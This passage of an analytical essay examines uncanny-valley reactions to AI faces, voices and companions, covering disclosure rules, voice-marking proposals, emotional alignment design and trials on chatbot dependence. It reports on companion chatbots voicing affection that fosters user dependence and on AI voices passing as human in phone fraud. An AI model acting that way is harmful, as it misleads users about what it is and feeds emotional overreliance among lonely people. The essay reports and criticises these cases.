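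*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how disclosure changes the feeling. German students spent about 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal answers with a partner. A language model playing invented students wrote some partners' answers, and real people wrote the rest. When partners were labeled human, the AI's answers produced more closeness than real people's did. Participants felt less close to partners labeled as AI and wrote them shorter replies, but closeness still grew during the exchange.

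Both sides can use this result. People grew closer to a partner they knew was an AI, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect, though less close than people who thought it was human, as Bores would hope. But the students saw the label at the start of one short session with a stranger. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year already knows it is an AI, so repeating the label may do much less, or may hurt more.

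Bores's argument rests on interrupting users rather than informing them, and a plain suggestion to take a break would also interrupt them. California's reminder both suggests a break and states that the chatbot is not human, so its effects will not show which part works. For users who treat the companion as an agreed fiction, as Freud's readers of fairy tales do, the statement could create the conflict that the fiction had prevented. Neither side has shown whether attached users find such a notice eerie, merely irritating, or painful.

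Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that some reminders may help if the wording and timing are right, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Researchers could randomly assign long-term users to receive New York's notice, a simple suggestion to take a break, or neither. They would need to ask about eeriness, distress and attachment separately, and to keep surveying people who stop using the companion.

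## Whether the aversion should shape design

Even after people read a notice that they are dealing with an AI, the face or voice its designers chose may give them the opposite impression for the rest of the conversation. Designers can keep a system clearly nonhuman, make all its features equally realistic, make it so lifelike that no flaw remains, or deliberately leave in some strangeness to signal that it is an AI. The best choice depends on which systems people find eerie and on whether designers should try to remove that feeling at all.

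### Staying clearly nonhuman

Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, and he told Kageki that "robots should be different from human beings". *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs* makes a fuller argument for medicine, recommending that AI systems for patients look and sound plainly unlike people ("xenomorphic" means strange in form). Designers then don't have to copy a human being perfectly, a task the paper considers almost insurmountable, and they avoid some human stereotypes. In one study, people thought a humanoid machine with long hair was better suited to housework and care, and less suited to technical work, than an otherwise identical machine with short hair. A system that does not resemble a doctor may also interfere less with patients' relationships with their doctors.

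A plain figure can still move people. In an interview translated by MacDorman, the puppet playwright Chikamatsu distinguishes the unreal, conceptual realism, surface realism and the real. Surface realism copies outward details but lacks soul. In conceptual realism, the audience cares because the events mean something to the characters, and a wooden puppet can achieve this.

Nonhuman designs avoid eeriness better for faces than for voices. Listeners in Schreibelmayr and Mara's study found the most mechanical voices the eeriest, so a designer who makes a voice less human to avoid eeriness may unsettle people more.

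A machine-like voice does not seem to make people more careful either. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, in either a warm voice with breaths and hesitations or a flat, low-pitched one. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half contradicted the participant. Participants found the flat voice colder and less trustworthy, though equally competent. When the recommendation contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases, with no significant difference between the voices.

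That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The result for confidence is firmer. Agreement raised people's confidence about one point more than contradiction did on a seven-point scale, and this gap was almost the same for both voices. But listeners rated even the warm voice as fairly artificial, so the experiment shows little about voices that could pass for human.

People also attribute minds to machines that look nothing like them, though less often than to humanlike ones. For *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked how it would explain its chores. The robots ranged from Toyota's Human Support Robot, which scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness, to the android Nadine, which scores 97. For all three, most answers mentioned a mental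 capacity, such as knowing what temperature the user prefers. Such answers were more common for the more humanlike robots, but participants rarely mentioned feelings.

### Making every cue match

If eeriness comes from mismatched features, designers can choose any degree of realism as long as they apply it throughout. Strait and colleagues' participants found humanlike heads on mechanical bodies eerier than androids that looked humanlike all over, which is good evidence for matching in still pictures. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) extends the idea to ability, warning that a humanoid form can create expectations that the system's intelligence does not meet, causing discomfort and reducing trust. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* adds that listeners expect a voice to suit its subject. The pooled studies support matching less strongly for voices than for faces and bodies.

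A bigger problem is deciding what the features should match. If they only have to match each other, a designer could mislead users by giving a human face, a human voice and tender messages, all equally convincing, to a system that feels nothing. If they have to match what the system can do, no single degree of realism is right, because a language model may write a better letter than its user though it has never tasted food. Matching is therefore more useful for checking a design than for choosing one.

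### Going past the valley

People like real human faces best, so a system that nobody could tell from a person should be as likeable as one, at least until people learned what it was. Voices are already close to this. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of voices in phone fraud, most listeners mistook six of eight AI-generated clips for human. They treated pauses and sounds like "umm" as signs of a real speaker, but the researchers had added hesitations and breathing to several of the AI clips.

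Most listeners also mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI, and they often judged a voice artificial because it was smooth and clear. With only 16 clips, the exact shares mean little, but the result suggests that more lifelike machines could harm even people who never use AI, by making it harder for honest callers to convince anyone that they are human.

Full lifelikeness also leaves little room for error. Mori compared it to carving a Buddha, where one last touch of the knife may ruin the statue. A companion would have to avoid such a mistake in every conversation, and one odd request made Emma fail.

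Lifelike design that avoids the aversion carries another risk. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of research on mental health chatbots, describes the worry that patients will believe a chatbot cares about them, become strongly attached, and feel disillusioned when they learn what it is. Disclosure prevents the false belief that a person is there. But Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people may still respond as if to a human mind when they know they are talking to a computer. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Disclosure therefore does more to answer the charge of deception than the worry about attachment.

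### Keeping some strangeness as a signal

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan want the voice itself to show that an AI is speaking. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they propose that every talking AI use a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. In a simple version, with x(t) as the original voice and y(t) as the result:

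y(t) = x(t) × [(1 − d) + d × cos(2πft)]

Here f is the frequency of the tone and d is the strength of the effect. If f is 30 hertz and d is 0.2, a 200-hertz component of the voice keeps 80 per cent of its strength, and two faint components appear at 170 and 230 hertz, each with 10 per cent of the original strength. The same happens to all the other frequencies in the voice, and the listener hears a buzz. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 per cent.

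Unlike a spoken notice, the buzz works in any language and in a clip one second long. It also doesn't limit what the system can do. In the comments, some readers who listened to the samples found the effect grating or even painful through headphones, one with poor hearing could barely follow the stronger version, and several thought it sounded more like a bad phone line than a robot. A handful of comments can't show how common these problems are, but engineers could test each complaint before anyone made the buzz compulsory.

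Schneier and Raghavan concede that fraudsters would leave the buzz out. They argue that a standard would still cover most AI voices, because most will come from a few large companies. But if all legitimate AI voices buzzed, people might wrongly assume that any voice without a buzz was human, which would help the fraudsters.

Such a signal only has to be recognisable, and making it eerie doesn't help with that. People would soon learn what the buzz meant, and they would still understand it after it stopped sounding strange. The experiment with the flat voice suggests that the signal may not make listeners more sceptical, since people could hear that the voice was mechanical and took its advice anyway.

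### Whether the feeling is a warning

Designers have a reason to heed eeriness apart from users' comfort. A humanlike machine seems to think, care or feel in ways that it probably does not. If people are uneasy because they sense this, a designer who removes the unease removes a warning without correcting the mismatch. The University of Kansas's findings on humanlike voice assistants lend this some support, since enjoyment made users less wary.

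The argument fails if eeriness does not rise and fall with the gap, and often it does not. A flawless voice clone misleads people more than a faulty one but unsettles them less. Emma was the same software just before the garbled screams as during them. With faces and voices, people mostly react to visible or audible flaws in the copy. Gray and Wegner's results concern minds, but they do not quite fit the argument either. Their participants read that a computer really could feel, so nothing about it was misleading, yet they were still very uneasy. People feel this unease when a machine clashes with what they expect of machines, and those expectations could be wrong.

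Even an unreliable warning such as eeriness is better than none when people have nothing else to go on, as on a call from a fraudster. That is a weak reason to leave an ordinary product eerie when its maker could tell users what it is. But a company that removes the eeriness without informing users in some other way leaves them worse off.

### Emotions that fit the system

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, ask whether people's feelings towards a system are appropriate, which is a different question from whether they are pleasant. They propose that designers make artificial entities evoke emotions that suit the entities' capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car does not. A design can fail in three ways:

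- Users overshoot when they feel more for a system than its status warrants, for example by giving up human relationships for a chatbot that feels nothing.
- They undershoot when they feel too little. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI with the inner life of a human adult in a bland box. It longs to live, but all it can display is a message asking whether to delete the program, "Y/N".
- They hit the wrong target when they mistake one state for another, as they would if a company trained a miserable assistant to express delight at working 168 hours a week.

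Appearance matters here because people rely on it when they decide what deserves concern. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in which 1,163 people chose between descriptions of AIs that differed in several features at once. Four features raised moral concern for an AI: a physical body, helpful behaviour, independent decisions and expressions of emotion. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), the paper on that experiment, notes that apparent emotion can also make an AI creepy. Designing a system to express emotion so that people will care about it may therefore unsettle them.

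For systems that might have moral status, Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest mixing familiar and unfamiliar features by default, such as combining a face and voice with shifting, formless shapes. The familiar features are meant to elicit concern, while the strange ones remind people that the system may have very different interests from theirs. For instance, deletion might not harm an AI that can copy itself the way death harms a person. They want people to sense "non-repulsive alterity", a difference that does not put them off.

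A human face among nonhuman shapes is a mismatch, and Strait and colleagues' participants found mismatched robots the eeriest. Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge this risk and say that designers may need another strategy if the mixture repels users. Nobody has tested whether a face can look different from a human one without looking wrong. A consistently drawn character seems more promising than a realistic face with one inhuman feature, because no part of it looks like a failed attempt at realism.

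The proposal also requires someone to know a system's moral status, and experts disagree about that. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that the design should then convey the uncertainty. A model could explain in conversation why its status is unclear, and a system that probably has goals but probably feels nothing could seem purposeful without seeming to suffer. In response to the charge of paternalism, they would probably let adults buy emotionally misleading products with clear labels but keep such products from children. They also exempt fiction, so someone may weep over a game character as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

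Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes a much simpler rule in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025). He wants companies to build AI that never claims feelings or a wish to live on its own. He thinks developers could soon build an AI that shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. They could do this without any new breakthrough, by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims of experience, a sense of self, apparent desires, planning and autonomy. He fears that many people would believe such an AI was conscious, become attached or deluded, and campaign for its rights at the expense of people and animals. He also wants designers to add "moments of disruption" that break the illusion, perhaps by law. These would be another kind of deliberate strangeness, in the system's behaviour instead of its sound.

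If no current AI can feel anything, Suleyman would object to many of the same designs as Schwitzgebel and Sebo. They disagree over the chance that some AI can. Suleyman sees no evidence of consciousness in today's systems and calls work on the welfare of AI models "both premature, and frankly dangerous". If he were wrong about a future system, his rule would produce a miserable assistant that cannot complain. As he points out, anyone can prompt today's models to plead for their lives, so the pleading shows very little. That is a reason to distrust such claims, but it does not show that the system feels nothing.

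His rule is also hard to follow in practice. He grants that memory, planning and autonomy make AI far more useful, and he hopes to build "the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable". A product with those features and an empathetic manner already has most of what he lists. A company can easily drop only the claims of feeling and selfhood.

### When the uncanny thing is a person

Jentsch's examples of the uncanny included mental illness and epileptic seizures as well as waxworks and automata. He thought seizures frighten onlookers because a body that normally seems to obey a mind suddenly looks like a mechanism. Diel and Lewis's listeners likewise found the voices of people with severe voice disorders uncanny. None of the people who provoked these reactions had done anything wrong or pretended to be something they were not.

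The philosopher David Livingstone Smith connects the feeling with dehumanisation. In *Uncanny dehumanization* (2021), he argues that contradiction, rather than Jentsch's uncertainty, makes things uncanny. Someone whose dog began to talk would not wonder whether it was a dog or a person, because it would seem to be both, and nothing can be wholly both. On Smith's account, people who dehumanise others face the same kind of contradiction. They see human beings but believe what others have told them, that these people are less than human. They cannot reconcile the two, so their victims come to seem uncanny and monstrous.

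Smith's theory is too narrow as a definition of the uncanny, since he ties it to living or once-living things and Diel found that people can find corridors uncanny. But his account of dehumanisation does not depend on that definition, and it shows why nobody should treat the feeling as a moral guide. People have felt it towards the sick, the disabled and the persecuted because of their own faulty ideas of what a human being should be.

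The aversion can prompt people to ask what a thing is, but they should decide how to treat it based on the answer, not the aversion. A defender of the feeling might say that people can trust it about machines and overrule it about human beings, since a person with a damaged voice has all the inner life he seems to have, while a chatbot that professes love may have none. This distinction is fair, but it depends on facts about the person and the chatbot that the feeling does not supply.

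If designers gave a machine a rasping voice or a jerky walk to signal that it isn't human, it would resemble someone who is ill or disabled, and users might come to perceive such people as machines. Even a neutral buzz in a machine's voice could cause trouble for people who speak through a speech synthesiser, unless their devices were exempt.

### Harms that feel pleasant

A system may also do harm without seeming eerie. In the conversations examined in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence after they confided a problem and the chatbot comforted them. One companion, Alaric, told its user, "You mean so much to me". One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because they had no one else to talk to. But sadness about being alone is different from eeriness, and it may send a person back to the chatbot.

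*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm). The table gives regression coefficients for three of these, where a positive number means a worse outcome.

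| Outcome | More daily time with the chatbot | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale 1 to 4) | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent at the end, and saw less of other people. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. All participants used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

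The trial is more informative about humanlike design, because the researchers assigned the voices. For a given amount of use, people assigned a voice fared slightly better than those assigned text, the opposite of what we would expect if sounding human made people dependent. Text conversations were also the most emotional, perhaps because people can type in private. The neutral voice had a cool, professional manner, but it lost its advantage among the people who talked longest. They used the chatbot more compulsively and socialised less than equally heavy users of text.

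These comparisons have two weaknesses. People used the engaging voice for about six minutes a day and text for about four, and the analysis controls for that time, so it no longer compares the groups exactly as they were randomly assigned. The instructions for each voice also changed the content of its replies.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 participants either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall difference between the groups in social health or relationships. Participants who most wanted company saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives. That link is a correlation, and the measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

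Neither trial measured eeriness, so neither shows directly that dependent users feel none. But people who prolong their conversations by choice are unlikely to be strongly repelled. Eeriness may still be worth heeding, since a warning about one problem need not detect all the others. However, a company would be wrong to conclude that its product is harmless just because nobody finds it unsettling.

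### One companion and one assistant

Suppose a company makes a companion that an adult talks to every evening, and an assistant that answers questions and phones businesses to make bookings. The table shows what each policy would require of four features.

| Feature | Clearly nonhuman | All cues matched | Fully lifelike | Some strangeness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | None, an icon or a drawing | As realistic as the voice | A moving, photographic face | A face with shifting, formless parts |
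| Voice | Plainly synthetic | As realistic as the face | Human, with breaths and hesitations | Human, with an added buzz |
| Memory | A list of stored facts | As good as the conversation suggests | Recollections that come up as a friend's would | Recollections with their date and source |
| Claims of feeling | None | Only if everything else is humanlike | Frequent and heartfelt | In character, with breaks in the illusion |

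The assistant does not need a face, since people can book a haircut without one, and a moving generated face is the feature most likely to go wrong. The companion's user may want a face, and a drawing is the safer choice, since many popular companion sites already use drawings. A photographic face like Emma's offers more presence but could frighten a lonely user when it fails. The mixed face that Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest should be tested in an experiment before it goes into a product.

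A clearly nonhuman design is much less attractive for the voice. Listeners find natural voices less eerie. The companion's user has also chosen the product and knows what it is, so a natural voice misleads her less than it would a stranger. The assistant, however, phones people who have not chosen to use it. An announcement at the start of the call would inform most of them without making the voice harder to understand, which matters especially for people with poor hearing. Adding a buzz to the voice would help someone who picked up the phone halfway through, but that may not be worth annoying everyone else.

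Research on eeriness has mostly overlooked memory, though *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) lists it with language and emotional responsiveness among the things that make chatbots seem human. For the assistant, a list of stored facts that the user can read and correct is enough. It would also make an unprompted reminder of something from months ago less creepy, because the user could see where it came from. The companion should have the same list, but it would be cruel to make it forget things on purpose to remind users that it is a machine. *From Reliance to Overreliance* quotes a user protesting that the chatbot asked for their name just after they told it their wife was cheating.

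An assistant that does tasks such as booking a table should not claim to have feelings. Sympathy does not help with the task, and some of Cheng and colleagues' participants disliked even an apology from an AI. Companions are a harder case, because matching their appearance to their claims of feeling is a poor guide to design. Jang and colleagues' students warmed more to a counselling program's invented pain when the program had a woman's photograph. A company that followed those ratings would add the photograph, but the claim of pain would be no truer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests that the label alone can change which mental capacities people attribute to a program, so "I missed you" may mean more to a companion's user than to an assistant's.

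A companion AI should not claim in earnest to have missed a user unless the company has good reason to think this is true, and at present it does not. If a user sets up a love story, a character in it can still pine for her, as one in a novel can, provided she can step out of the story at any time and get a straight answer. That answer should acknowledge the uncertainty about whether an AI could feel anything, and the company should not train the companion to give it in a lover's voice.
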